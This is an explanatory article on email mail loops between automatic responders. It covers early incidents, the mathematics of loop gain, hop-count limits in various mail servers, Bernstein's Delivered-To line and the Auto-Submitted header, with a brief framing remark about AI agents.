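# Mail loops between automatic repliers, and what the rules that stop them suggest for AI agents

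## What a mail loop is and how fast it grows

A mail loop is a series of emails that programs keep sending one another without a person writing them. It starts when one program's message triggers an automatic reply or forward from a second program, which in turn triggers the first program again. Such loops have filled disks and overloaded mail servers since the 1970s, and engineers have developed rules against them. AI agents, programs that use a language model to read messages and act on them, can get into similar loops once they have their own email or chat accounts.

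*Email "autoresponder"* (Haverty, 2010) is a first-hand account of a very early mail loop. In about 1975, Haverty wrote the mail daemon, a background program that handled all the mail, for a PDP-10 computer at MIT. Whenever a message came in for a user, the daemon could run a program of that user's own, which needed only a few lines of code (Haverty, 2012, *propagation of early email?*). Haverty announced the feature one spring, and within minutes somebody had written a vacation responder, a program that answers every message with a note that its owner is away. Lots of people started using it.

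One Friday afternoon at the start of the holidays, several people switched on their responders and left for a week. One of them also wrote to the whole group to say so. Another vacationer's responder replied to the whole group with an apology for missing the message. The other vacationers' responders answered that apology with their own, which also went to everybody. The PDP-10's processor use rose to 100% and its free disk space dropped fast.

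Haverty was writing some 35 years later and could not say whether this happened in 1975 or 1976. He also gave no count of the people or the messages. But the story doesn't depend much on his memory, because responders that answer every message, and send each answer to everybody, would produce a flood.

### The parts of an email that matter

An email has an envelope and contents, like a letter. *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) describes the envelope as the information servers need to move the message. The contents consist of a header (named fields such as From, To and Subject) and a body (the text and any attachments). Readers never see the envelope, which one server passes to the next in the commands of SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol.

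A message can carry three different addresses to which an answer might go. From gives the author's address. Reply-To, which the author may add, overrides From when a recipient presses Reply. The return path is the address in the envelope to which failure notices go, and the server that makes the final delivery copies it into the header as a line named Return-Path. A newsletter might have its editor in From, a letters desk in Reply-To and, as its return path, a mailbox that only a program reads. Mailing lists also commonly use a separate return path, as Klensin (2025) notes in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, so that errors go to the list's maintainer instead of the message's author. A return path can also be empty, which engineers write as `<>`, to signal that other programs should not answer.

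Klensin's text is the latest revision of the SMTP specification and is due to replace RFC 5321 of 2008. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, publishes its standards.) The IETF's steering group has approved the revision, according to the *Protocol Action* notice, but in May 2026 the IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications* page still listed it in the editors' queue.

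Two more header fields record a message's route and identity. Every server that accepts a message must add a Received line at the top of the header, giving its own name, the name of the machine that sent it the message, and the time. No mail program may change or delete existing Received lines, so they list the servers the message has passed through, newest first. The Message-ID is a globally unique identifier that the sending side gives to each message. A reply is a new message, so it gets a new Message-ID. Haverty thought, though he was unsure of his memory, that the MIT episode was part of the reason for having such a field, since a clever enough responder could use it to detect a loop.

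A bounce is an automatic notice that delivery has failed. A server that has accepted a message and then can't deliver it has to send a bounce to the return path. Like any other automatic mail, bounces can contribute to loops.

Crocker treats a mailing list as a user in its own right, although to subscribers it looks like one more stop on the message's route. Delivery is complete when the message reaches the list's address. The list software then posts a new message to all the subscribers and tries to preserve the original author information. A subscriber's program therefore receives a message with one party's name in From and another party's address in the return path, and has to choose one of them to reply to.

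### Programs that answer mail

A responder is a program that answers incoming messages without a person writing the answer. Each answer it sends is an automatic reply. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a standards document better known as RFC 3834, sorts responders by the party they act for.

A service responder gives access to some service by mail. It is permanently tied to an address, and people who write to that address presumably want an automatic answer. Moore's examples are an archive that sends out files on request and a calendar that takes appointments. A personal responder acts for a single recipient, whether or not that person also reads the mail. The classic example is the Unix program "vacation", but Moore also includes any program that reads the mail for one address, tries to classify the contents and chooses its answer accordingly. A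 group responder acts for a large set of recipients, using criteria that the individual recipients do not set. Moore's example is a virus scanner that filters all the mail for a server and writes to the sender when it rejects or alters a message.

The distinction matters because behavior that suits one class of responder can be wrong for another. A service responder may send a very long answer in a format that only a machine can read, since the sender asked for it. A personal responder should send a few lines of plain text, on the assumption that a person will read them. A vacation responder can also skip an answer without much harm, whereas a service responder that skips one has failed at its purpose, so it is harder to keep out of loops.

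Programs also send change-of-address notices, delivery reports, warnings from filters, and "challenges" that ask a sender to show some sign of being human before a message is delivered. Any of these can become part of a loop if the program that receives it replies.

### Forwarding loops, reply loops and storms among people

In a forwarding loop, one message circulates among servers or addresses. Its author, subject and text stay the same, but its header grows by a few Received lines at each pass. James Bray posted an example in *bouncing messages* (1983). On 14 June 1983, two machines, SRI-Unix and BRL-VGR, passed a message back and forth until its header had twelve Received lines. According to the timestamps, it reached BRL-VGR six times between 9:59 and 13:28 Eastern time, and each circuit took between 31 and 62 minutes. The message itself was a story about a mail loop, in which two professors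 left for the summer with their responders on and the whole network slowly came to a halt.

Two distribution lists can also form a loop if each is a member of the other. A message to either list then goes round both, and the ordinary members get another copy at every pass. Haverty (2019), in *DMARC (was "Father of e-Marketing")*, remembered such messages filling the MIT disk two or three times before he worked out what was happening. The fix was a rule that deleted an incoming message if its subject, sender and body all matched those of a recent one, which works because a forwarded message stays the same.

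In a reply loop, responders answer one another, and each answer is a new message with a new Message-ID and a new set of Received lines. A program that counted Received lines would have caught the circulating message Bray saw but missed the MIT vacation replies, however many there were, so each kind of loop needs its own remedy.

People replying by hand can produce traffic much like a mail loop's. In 1997, staff on Bedlam DL3, a large internal mailing list at Microsoft, kept replying to the whole list, mostly to say "Me too" or to beg everyone else to stop replying to all. *i survived bedlam3* (Bliss, 2013), a first-hand account, put 13,000 names on the list and cited an estimate of over 15 million emails in about an hour, or 195 GB of traffic. CBS News' *More than 11,000 at Microsoft said to be ensnared in "reply all"* (2019) gave 25,000 people for the same event, so the size of the list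 is uncertain. On either figure, few people wrote anything, since 15 million deliveries take about 1,150 replies to 13,000 mailboxes, or 600 replies to 25,000.

In that case the list multiplied the messages but people wrote the replies, so a header that marks automatic mail would have made no difference. People stop replying when they get bored, go home or are told to stop by the IT department. Microsoft has since built a separate defence against reply-all storms, described in *Reply All Storm Protection in Exchange Online* (2020), and the conventions against mail loops do not cover such storms.

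### Gain, or whether a loop dies out

The gain, *g*, is the average number of new automatic messages that one automatic message sets off in the next round. It determines whether a chain of automatic replies fades, holds steady or grows exponentially.

Start with one automatic message. The next round has *g* messages on average, the round after that has *g*², and the *n*th round has *g*ⁿ. The expected total, with the first message included, is

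S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If *g* is below 1, this sum is finite. Multiplying every term by *g* gives the same series without its leading 1, so gS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 gives an expected total of 2 messages, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. The chain dies out for any gain below 1, but more slowly as the gain approaches 1. At a gain of exactly 1, each round adds one more message, so the total has no limit. Above 1, each round adds more messages than the one before.

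| Gain | Messages in round 1 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |

These are averages, and a particular chain can run longer or shorter. Two programs that always send exactly one reply will continue until something outside stops them. If chance decides whether each reply goes out, and the gain is 1 only on average, every chain eventually ends, although its expected length is infinite. Chains can also die out when the gain is above 1. If each message has a three-in-four chance of setting off two replies and otherwise sets off none, the gain is 1.5, but one chain in three still dies out (the chance *q* of dying out satisfies q = ¼ + ¾q², which gives ⅓). The other two in three grow without limit. A system with a gain above 1 can therefore run for some time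 before a loop runs away and anyone notices the problem.

Gunnar Evermann (2001), in *mail loops*, reported a case of doubling that "got out of hand fairly quickly". He ran Mailman, a program that manages mailing lists and takes commands by mail at a special address. Somebody sent a request to that address, then turned on automatic vacation replies in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program. Mailman answered the request, and Outlook sent back two vacation messages. Mailman couldn't parse either of them, so it replied to each with an error message, and Outlook answered the two error messages with four more vacation messages.

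In that exchange, Outlook had a gain of two, sending two messages for each one it received, and Mailman had a gain of one. The gains multiply over a full round trip, so each message from Mailman led to 2 × 1 = 2 more. Evermann gave no total, but on this pattern Mailman would send 1,024 error messages in the tenth round trip, bringing the exchange to 4,093 messages. If Outlook had sent only one vacation message each time, the total after ten round trips would be 21. Evermann was right that this would have been bad too, because a loop of that kind doesn't stop on its own.

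In a loop between two parties, the gains are multiplied, so the product is zero if either gain is zero. Either side can therefore stop the loop by not replying, whatever the program at the other end does.

The MIT vacationers did worse than Evermann's user because their responders wrote to the whole group. Haverty mentions "several" people. If there were five, and each responder answered every message except its own, a message from one of the five would make the other four responders each reply to all. Each reply would reach four responders and set off four more, so the gain is 4. The first round has 4 automatic messages, the second has 16, and the sixth has 4,096, for a total of 5,460 over the six rounds. Each of these also goes to every colleague who is still at work, which helps to explain what happened to the disk. In general, *n* responders that reply to all have a gain of *n* − 1, so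 two keep up a steady exchange and three double the number of messages every round.

Programmers call this *sorcerer's apprentice mode*. The 1999 entry in FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, defines it as a bug in which one message causes several to be sent, each of which triggers the same bug when it arrives. The name comes from Goethe's poem via Disney's *Fantasia*, and programmers use it especially for loops of bounce messages. The Jargon File's *software laser* entry compares a bounce loop to light between two mirrors, where each photon excites more until the beam escapes, and reports at least two publicised incidents by mid-1993. Moore's document warns of the same mode and recommends that an automatic reply should in general have only one recipient. That rule wouldn't end a loop between two responders, but it removes the easiest way for the gain to exceed 1.

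Automatic replies can produce a very large burst of mail without forming a loop. Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006) describes a message sent to an internal list of 2,500 people with the list itself in the From field. The sender tried to recall the message. Outlook handles recalls at the recipient's end, so every recipient's copy of Outlook sent a report of success or failure to the apparent sender. If those reports went to the list, and the list passed each one to every member, that makes 6.25 million deliveries. But a recall report presumably sets off no further reports, so the gain was 2,500 for one round and zero afterwards, and the episode ended once the servers had delivered the backlog. A small exchange with a gain of 1 would eventually produce more mail, because it would continue until something stopped it.

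### Delay, or how fast a loop runs

How fast a loop grows depends on its gain and on how long each round takes, which can be a second or half a day. If a round trip takes time *d* and multiplies the messages by *G*, then after time *t* the latest round has about G^(t/d) messages. Evermann's loop had a *G* of 2. With a round trip of ten seconds, it would reach 1,024 error messages per round in under two minutes and a million in about three and a half. With a round trip of an hour, it would take ten hours to reach 1,024 and twenty to reach a million, and somebody would probably notice in between.

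The faster messages arrive, the faster a mail loop grows. *Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders* (dm, 1985) describes a version of the vacation story in which two responders answered each other until one of the machines ran out of disk space. They were on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, where machines connected on demand. The poster was thankful that UUCP, another system for passing mail between Unix machines, connected only once every few hours. During a week's holiday, two responders will exchange 42 messages if each takes four hours to arrive, and 604,800 if each takes one second.

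Delaying replies slows a loop but doesn't end it. With a gain of 1 or more, a loop continues even if a responder waits an hour before it answers, and the delay only helps if someone steps in or comes home before the disk is full. With a gain below 1, the chain dies out even if every reply is instant.

In practice, the machine's capacity limits exponential growth. Once the processor is fully busy, as the PDP-10's was, messages wait in a queue and each round takes longer than the last. Under the rules in Klensin's text, a server that fails to hand over a message should keep it and try again, generally after at least 30 minutes, and give up only after four or five days. These rules make sense for ordinary mail, because machines on a network go down and come back, but in a loop they mean that an overloaded server that turns messages away can expect many of them back later.

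### Three test cases

Any set of rules against reply loops has to cope with at least three situations.

Two vacation responders can form a loop. Ana writes to Ben, switches on her responder and leaves. Ben is already away, so his responder answers Ana, hers answers Ben, and so on. Each message triggers exactly one more, so the gain is 1, and the exchange lasts until one of them comes back or something breaks. Moore describes this loop, and administrators have met it in practice. In *Stopping out-of-office auto-reply mail loops*, Andrew Lewis asked for help preventing it among the users of his own mail server. He wanted the server to check whether the sender also had an automatic reply switched on and, if so, not reply. That would work for senders in his own database, but the server can't look up senders at other companies, so their messages have to carry the information.

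A loop can also form when a help desk takes Ben's place. Ana writes to it about a bill and then goes away. The help desk's software treats every incoming message as a new ticket and acknowledges it, Ana's responder answers the acknowledgement, and the software opens another ticket. The gain is again 1, but Ana has a personal responder, while the help desk has something close to a service responder, although the customers who write to it may well be hoping for a person. The software is there to acknowledge mail, so its owners will be reluctant to have it stop replying. Each acknowledgement also has a new ticket number, so a rule like MIT's, which deleted messages that matched earlier ones, would find no match. At one round trip a minute, the staff would have 1,440 new tickets from Ana to deal with after a day.

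The third situation is a mailing list on which five subscribers have their vacation responders on. A sixth subscriber posts a question, and all five responders answer. If they reply to the list, each reply reaches the other four responders, so the gain is 4, as in the MIT example. If they reply to the author, she gets five vacation notices and the chain ends, unless she also has a responder on, in which case she is in five separate loops with a gain of 1 each. If they reply to the return path, and the list has put its own error mailbox there, the five notices go to that mailbox and the chain stops, unless a program at that address replies.

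## Counting hops to stop a circulating message

A server can recognise a forwarding loop by counting the message's Received lines, a number known as the hop count. A circulating message gains lines at every pass, so it ends up with far more than ordinary mail usually has. If the hop count exceeds a set limit, the server treats the message as looping and stops delivering it.

Mail servers differ in when they count hops and which header lines they include. Exim, a mail server for Unix machines, counts the Received lines when a message is due for delivery, according to Exim's *Main configuration*. If the count exceeds its limit, Exim abandons the delivery and generates an error message. Sendmail, an older mail server, counts when the message comes in. It also counts three rarer header lines (Via, X400-Received and Mail-From), according to O'Reilly's *Sendmail, 3rd Edition*. If the count exceeds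 its limit, sendmail bounces the message with the error "too many hops".

### A message between two misconfigured servers

Suppose Ben's company replaces its mail server. The administrator sets the old server to forward Ben's mail to the new one, but the new one still has a rule that sends Ben's mail to the old one. Both run Exim with its default limit of 30 Received lines. Ana writes to Ben from another company, and her message has two Received lines when it reaches the old server.

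1. The old server adds line 3. Three is below the limit, so it passes the message to the new server.
2. The new server adds line 4 and passes the message back.
3. The old server adds all the odd-numbered lines and the new server all the even ones, up to line 30. Thirty is not more than 30, so the new server passes the message on once more.
4. The old server adds line 31, finds too many lines, abandons the delivery and sends Ana a bounce.

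The two servers have accepted the message 29 times between them. At one second per transfer, the loop lasts about half a minute. Anyone who reads the header afterwards will see the two server names alternating, which shows where the fault is.

Some programs refuse the message during the transfer instead. MailMarshal, a mail filter, answers "554 Too many hops", according to LevelBlue's *Change the Hop Count limit*. Under the rules in Klensin, the server that was trying to send a refused message stays responsible for it, so the other server in the loop has to notify Ana that the message wasn't delivered.

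If Ana worked at the same company, and the faulty rules covered everybody's mail, the bounce sent to her would loop too. As a new message, it would start with a count of zero and climb to 31 again. But a bounce has an empty return path, and under Klensin's text a server must not send a failure notice about such a message, so there would be no third loop.

### The recommended limit and the actual ones

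Klensin's text calls counting Received lines "an effective, although rarely optimal, method" of detecting loops. It recommends a large limit, "normally at least 100 Received entries", and requires every server to have some way of detecting and stopping trivial loops. The 2008 version has the same passage, and O'Reilly's book notes that RFC 2821, the version before that, already suggested 100.

The revision leaves this advice unchanged, so its delayed publication doesn't matter here. In April 2026, the IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)* page listed the revision as "MISSREF", meaning the editors were holding it until another document it refers to was ready.

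Many programs set a limit much lower than 100. Microsoft's *HopCount Metabase Property* gives a default of 10 for the mail service in Windows Server 2003, while Microsoft's *Setting the Message Hop Count* gives 15. They may differ because the first page describes a stored setting and the second describes a box in an administration window.

Sources also disagree about Exchange, Microsoft's mail server for organisations. Microsoft's reference for the 2010 to 2019 versions lists a default of 30, but a configuration checker on PowerShell Gallery lists 60. Microsoft's page is closer to the source, but it covers four versions, and the default may have changed between them. An administrator would do better to check the value on the server.

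The table also draws on SparkPost's *mail_loop* for the Momentum server, Debian's copy of the Postfix manual, SME Server's *Qpsmtpd:loop* for qmail, and a Cisco support page for the company's mail filter.

| Mail software | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 | 10 or 15 | Microsoft |
| Momentum (basic configuration) | 20 | SparkPost |
| sendmail | 25 | O'Reilly |
| MailMarshal | 25 | LevelBlue |
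| Exim | 30 | Exim |
| Exchange 2010–2019 | 30 or 60 | Microsoft, PowerShell Gallery |
| Postfix | 50 | Debian |
| qmail | 100, with Delivered-To lines included in the count | SME Server |
| Cisco Email Security Appliance | 100 | Cisco |

O'Reilly's book recommends 50 or more for sendmail, twice the program's own default.

### What a low limit costs

A server whose hop limit is too low bounces legitimate mail. D. J. Bernstein, who wrote qmail, reported in *Tools in the war on mail loops* (1997) that some legitimate messages took as many as 20 hops. A server with a limit of 10 or 15 would have rejected them.

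Routes within organisations have since become more complicated. Jackson (2020), in *Default received_headers_max should be increased dramatically*, proposed raising Exim's limit from 30 to 100 after a report that a server with a limit of 25 had blocked a genuine message. Jackson had also just sent a message to a distribution list at work and received a copy with 17 Received lines. Jobs that one machine used to do, adding a single line, may now be split among several machines that each add a line. Exchange adds three lines each time a message passes through, and Microsoft's hosted version adds four, so a company moving from one to the other can add seven. Spam filters add more, and many of these numbers multiply if the message goes through a forwarding address or a mailing list.

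In reply, Pennock (2020) agreed that mail systems had become more complex internally but thought that routes between organisations had become simpler, since chains of mailing lists were now rare. He had only ever seen a message reach 30 lines because of a loop, but he still found 100 reasonable. Dukhovni (2020) also replied, pointing out that Postfix stops at 50, so a message that Exim let through with 60 lines would bounce at the next Postfix server. A message has to stay within the lowest limit on its route, and an administrator controls only some of the servers on that route. Dukhovni suggested 50, but Exim's manual still gives 30.

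A genuine message hit that default in 2023. Graeme Vetterlein's Exim server reported a suspected loop, and he traced this to a message from IBM with 29 Received lines, all apparently legitimate. Dukhovni (2023) called it "an impressive hop count" and asked whether the message had gone through mailing lists and a forwarding address. Vetterlein told the Exim-users (2023) mailing list that he had decided to raise the limit to 50 because he expected later messages to take the same route. Schlichting (2023), an administrator at the Freie Universität Berlin, already used 50. Messages there very rarely reached that limit, and those that did were all spam whose senders had forged too many header lines.

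These are a few administrators' experiences, and nobody in the discussion had measured how many lines genuine messages have. But they suggest that limits of 25 and 30 are now low enough to catch some genuine mail, and that a limit of 50 seldom does.

### What a high limit costs

A higher hop limit lets a loop run longer. Tenable's *DISA Microsoft Exchange 2019 Mailbox Server STIG v2r2*, a copy of a US defence configuration guide, warns that a limit that is too high can congest the network and one that is too low can leave mail undelivered. It sets the limit at 60.

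A higher limit adds little work when only one message is circulating. The message that Bray saw in 1983 took about 42 minutes to go round and gained two lines each time. At that pace it would have exceeded a limit of 25 lines after about eight and a half hours, and a limit of 100 after about a day and a half. The higher limit would have meant 75 more transfers. Jackson argued that faster computers make it less urgent to stop a loop. This is true of a loop like Bray's, because the limit fixes the total work however fast the machines are, but not of one that makes extra copies at each pass.

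A hop count also can't show whether a message is still in a loop or has already left it. In *More intelligent mail loop detection*, Youngman described mail that arrived with a surprisingly large number of Received lines because a server elsewhere had repeatedly added its own name. The mail had left the loop by the time it reached his servers, but they bounced it anyway. He asked whether Exim could instead check if a message had already passed through his own servers. Exchange has a similar check, a second limit of 8 by default that applies only to Received lines with local server addresses.

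### When Received lines go missing

The count works only if each server adds its Received line and leaves the existing ones alone. Cisco says that removing Received lines is a common cause of runaway loops. Its appliance stops a message at 100 of these lines. The appliance also lets administrators remove them, but Cisco asks them not to without a very good reason.

Some administrators have reasons to remove Received lines, which can reveal the names of machines on a private network, as Klensin's text acknowledges. The lines can also cause mailing-list messages to bounce. The list program ezmlm keeps the Received lines of the messages it distributes, so mail that has passed through a list and then a sublist can exceed the limit on a badly configured sendmail server. The ezmlm-idx FAQ's *Limiting Received headers in outgoing messages* describes a way to limit them. This gets the mail through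 but removes some of the evidence that later servers would need to detect a loop.

A server that fails to add its own line does less harm than one that deletes other servers' lines. Exim, for example, adds no Received line if an administrator sets the text of that line to empty. If the new server at Ben's company did this, Ana's message would gain one line per circuit instead of two, and the loop would last about twice as long before the old server stopped it. If the new server deleted all the existing lines at each pass, the count would never rise above about two, and the message would circulate until somebody noticed, whatever the limit.

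For cases like this, Cisco suggests a filter on its appliance that adds a private header line the first time it handles a message, a differently named one the second time, and so on up to nine. On the tenth pass, the filter finds all nine, notifies an administrator and drops the message. This count still works if the other server deletes every Received line, as long as it keeps the private ones.

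### Bernstein's analysis and the Delivered-To line

Bernstein set out to show that qmail's programs could not by themselves keep a loop going forever. He considered every program that receives a message and sends one or more as a result, including ordinary servers that pass mail along. Each message is a normal message, a bounce, or a "double bounce", which tells the local administrator that a bounce has failed.

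Qmail sorts messages into three classes: normal messages, bounces and double bounces. A qmail program can pass a message on within its class, which adds at least one hop, or it can answer a normal message with a bounce or a bounce with a double bounce. It never answers a double bounce or goes back to an earlier class. If programs refuse messages with more than 100 hops, each class allows about 100 steps, so any chain must end after roughly 300. The proof covers only programs that follow these rules, and Bernstein warned that other people's servers could defeat any method of preventing loops.

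Such a limit still lets a message go round many times, so Bernstein wanted to stop loops earlier. Between servers, he relied on a measure of distance. A domain can publish a list of the servers that accept its mail, each with a preference number that is lower the closer the server is to the destination. If each server passes mail only to one with a lower number than its own, a message can't return to a server it has already visited. The two servers at Ben's company looped because their administrator's rules sent mail back and forth regardless of distance.

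Distance doesn't help when a program at the message's address forwards it, because the message then has a new destination and the measurement starts again. For this case Bernstein used another header line, Delivered-To. A forwarding program or mailing list first looks for a Delivered-To line with its own address. If it finds an exact match, it refuses the message. Otherwise it adds that line and sends the message on.

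An IETF draft describes two mailing lists, A and B, that are members of each other. Somebody writes to list A, which adds "Delivered-To: A" and sends the message to its members, including list B. List B adds "Delivered-To: B" and sends the message to its own members, including list A. List A finds its own address in the header and rejects the message after one circuit. If only a hop limit of 100 stopped the loop, and each circuit added two Received lines, the message would go round about 50 times.

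MIT's earlier remedy was to delete repeated messages, which required a record of recent mail. A Delivered-To line travels with the message, so a forwarding program needs to know only its own address to recognise a message that returns, even after a week. This works only if the other servers keep the line.

### How much damage a finite loop can do

Bernstein called hop counting "a weapon of last resort". It stops every infinite forwarding loop if servers implement it correctly, but he argued that even a finite loop can do "practically infinite damage".

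Bernstein's example was a user with accounts on three machines who wants every message to arrive at all three. The user sets each account to forward to the other two. A message to the first account becomes two copies, then four, then eight. A hop limit eventually stops every copy, but each copy that exceeds the limit causes a bounce to the original sender. Bernstein calculated that a limit of 50 would produce 2⁵⁰ bounces, or 1,125,899,906,842,624.

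The same calculation with sendmail's limit of 25 gives 2²⁵, or 33,554,432 bounces. At a thousand messages a second, servers could send them all in a little over nine hours, so the loop is finite in practice as well as in theory. The total is still more than twice the estimated traffic of Microsoft's Bedlam storm, and all of it would go to one person. At the same rate, 2⁵⁰ bounces would take over 35,000 years. Bernstein's phrase is therefore an exaggeration for a limit of 25 but fair for 50, because the disks would fill or someone would shut down the servers long before the loop reached the limit.

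These figures assume that the number of copies doubles each time a message gains one Received line. If each forwarding step adds three lines, as a pass through Exchange does, the copies have only a third as many chances to double:

| Hop limit | Copies, one line per doubling | Copies, three lines per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 256 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 1,024 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 65,536 |
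| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 8.6 billion |

So the complicated routes that get genuine mail bounced also make this kind of loop less destructive. But even if each doubling adds three lines, a limit of 100 allows billions of copies. The standard's advice is safe for a loop with a gain of 1, so something else has to stop a loop with a gain of 2 before it reaches the limit.

Delivered-To can do that even if some machines don't check for it. If two of Bernstein's three machines check, the message goes round only a few times. If just one does, the other two keep forwarding the message to each other, and at each pass they also send a copy to the machine that follows the rule, which has to refuse it. The gain between those two is 1 instead of 2, and Bernstein estimated a total of a few hundred bounces with typical hop limits.

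### Why hop counts miss reply loops

A reply has a new header, so its hop count starts from zero. Suppose mail between Ana and Ben passes through four servers in each direction. Ana's message reaches Ben with four Received lines. His responder sends an answer, which has none when it leaves and four when it reaches Ana. Her responder does the same. After a thousand replies, the latest message still arrives with only four Received lines, so its hop count is no different from that of ordinary mail.

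Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because the limit of 3 needed to stop this loop would also stop Ana's first message and everything else sent by that route. The help desk that opens 1,440 tickets a day for Ana has the same problem. So does a mailing list whose subscribers' responders answer one another, because each automatic reply reaches the list as a new post.

Delivered-To lines are usually lost in the same way, because a responder that writes a new header leaves out the record of where the earlier message has been. Some of Bernstein's qmail programs avoid this by copying the existing Received and Delivered-To lines into the reply. Most responders don't copy them, and a sender can't make someone else's responder do it.

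Axway's *Detecting routing and message loops using EMF*, a support note for a mail filter, makes the same distinction. When a message has 100 Received lines, the filter detects a "routing loop", in which servers pass the same message back and forth. To stop a "message loop", the administrator has to work out what the messages have in common and write a rule.

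## The Auto-Submitted header: marking mail that no person wrote

A responder can break a reply loop by not answering other responders' messages, but it first has to recognise them. The simplest way is for each responder to add a marker to its replies, such as a header or message type that identifies them as sent automatically. Email's standard marker is the Auto-Submitted header field.

### From X.400 to internet mail

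Moore credits the idea to X.400, an international email standard that once competed with internet mail. In March 1995, Jacob Palme of Stockholm University proposed an Auto-Submitted field for internet mail in *Additional RFC 822 heading attributes* (Palme, 1995). The field could be set to "no", "auto-generated", "auto-replied" or "auto-forwarded", and responders were not to answer "auto-replied" mail. By July, Palme (1995) had moved the field to its own draft.

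Palme's later drafts went further and tried to count the replies in a loop. Under *The auto-submitted e-mail header fields* (Palme, 1997), a program that answered a message with the marker had to label its own answer "inter-application" and could add a number. The number started at 0 and rose by 1 with each automatic answer to an automatic message. Ana and Ben's vacation responders would have used it like this:

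1. Ana writes to Ben by hand, so her message has no Auto-Submitted field.
2. Ben's responder answers with "auto-replied". There is no number, which counts as 0.
3. Ana's responder answers with "inter-application 1".
4. Ben's responder answers with "inter-application 2", and so on.

If Ben's responder does not answer any message numbered 5 or higher, the exchange ends when Ana's responder sends number 5. By then, the two programs have sent six messages.

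An earlier version of the draft used a decreasing count instead. Palme explained that switching to an increasing count moved control over loops from the sender to the recipient. In the earlier version, the first program would presumably write how many more automatic answers it allowed, and each responder would subtract one. If Ana's responder started at a million, Ben's would send about half a million replies before the count ran out. With an increasing count, each recipient sets its own limit, as mail servers do for hop counts.

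The count was controversial, though Palme's drafts don't record the arguments. In July 1997 he split the proposal in two. *The Auto-Submitted, Supersedes and Expires E-mail Headers* (Palme, 1997) described the field without loop control and was meant to become a regular standard. Palme had removed the value "no" from an earlier version, but he restored it here because some programs already used it. *Loop control for the Auto-Submitted e-mail header* (Palme, 1997) was meant only as an experimental standard. It turned the count into a parameter called "loopstep", which started at 1. In Ana and Ben's exchange, loopstep would have equalled the reply depth, the number of automatic messages in a row since a person last wrote.

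Neither draft became a standard. Palme last revised the loop-control draft in March 1998 and the main draft in February 1999, by then titled *The Auto-Submitted and Expires Headers in E-mail* (Palme, 1999). According to Moore, the proposal passed the IETF's last call for comments without significant objections but then stalled over insubstantial ones. In 2004, Moore included a slightly simplified version of Palme's definition in RFC 3834, without the loop count.

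### What was lost with the count

If every responder ignores automatic mail, the reply depth never exceeds 1, so there is no need to count replies. A count is useful when programs have good reason to answer one another a few times. In 2008, Ned Freed wrote on the ietf-mta-filters mailing list that some of his users relied on notifications that set off further notifications. He planned to count the Auto-Submitted fields in each message and stop at a threshold, normally 1, which operators could raise. But another participant pointed out that RFC 3834 allows only one Auto-Submitted field per message, so the count could never exceed 1.

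The standard allows optional parameters after the field's value and reserves names beginning with "x-" for experiments between consenting parties. Two organisations could therefore agree to include a number in the field, as in "auto-replied; x-loopstep=3". A program that didn't know the parameter could ignore it, but would still have to recognise the message as automatic.

Palme's count would not have protected Ben against a responder that ignored it. If Ana's responder sent its answers without an Auto-Submitted field, each would look like a new message from a person, and Ben's responder would restart the count at 0. A count also requires each program to copy the number from the message it answers and increase it, whereas RFC 3834 only requires a program to write a fixed word.

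### The values and the rule

The field consists of its name, a colon and one value, sometimes followed by parameters or a comment. RFC 3834 defines the first three values in the table. RFC 5436, a 2009 standard for mail filters that send notifications by email, added "auto-notified".

| Value | What it labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| no | A message from a person | A letter from Ana |
| auto-generated | A message that a program sent without being asked by another message | A nightly backup report |
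| auto-replied | A program's direct answer to another message | Ben's vacation notice |
| auto-notified | A filter's notice that a message has arrived | An alert to Ben's second address |

Mail from a person normally has no Auto-Submitted field, though the rare sender who wants to be explicit can set it to "no". A message that a person wrote and sent must not be marked "auto-generated" or "auto-replied". Bounces may be marked "auto-replied" but not "auto-generated", although Moore noted that some widely used mail servers were labelling them "auto-generated" at the time.

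The central rule is that responders SHOULD NOT answer a message whose Auto-Submitted field has any value other than "no". This includes values the responder doesn't recognize, so one written in 2004 would not answer messages marked "auto-notified". The rule is broader than Palme's first proposal, which applied only to replies. A backup report isn't a reply, but sending Ben's vacation notice to the program that sent the report would also be useless.

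In IETF standards, "SHOULD NOT" is weaker than "MUST NOT" because it allows exceptions where the implementers have understood and weighed the consequences. Moore's document describes information services that exist to take requests from other programs. These services need an exception, since they would be useless if they never answered automatic mail. Moore's example for vacation programs is stricter than the rule, and under it the program does not answer any message that has the field, even with the value "no".

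A second recommendation is that every automatic reply should have the value "auto-replied". Ben's vacation notice might then have this header:

```
From: Ben <ben@example.org>
To: ana@example.com
Subject: Auto: Away until Monday
Message-ID: <7731@example.org>
In-Reply-To: <2048@example.com>
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
```

The word "Auto:" in the subject line is only for human readers. It may be translated into other languages, and Moore warns that programs should not rely on it.

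### The registry and the 2026 draft

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the official list of mail header fields. *Maintenance of the IANA Message Header Field Registries* (Gondwana, 2026), a draft dated 29 July 2026, proposes two changes to the entry for Auto-Submitted. It would add RFC 5436 to the entry's references, which so far list only RFC 3834, and mark the field as a "trace field". Trace fields, which include Received, are fields whose position in the header matters.

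Gondwana's previous version had argued against the second change because the responder sets the field, a message can have only one, and its position means nothing. The July version said this was wrong, because RFC 5436 makes Auto-Submitted a trace field and fixes its position. A filter's notification can include the Received lines of the message that triggered it, and the Auto-Submitted field goes above them to separate them from the notification's own Received lines. Such a notification keeps the earlier hops in its count, so a chain of them would eventually reach a hop limit, unlike Ana and Ben's vacation notices.

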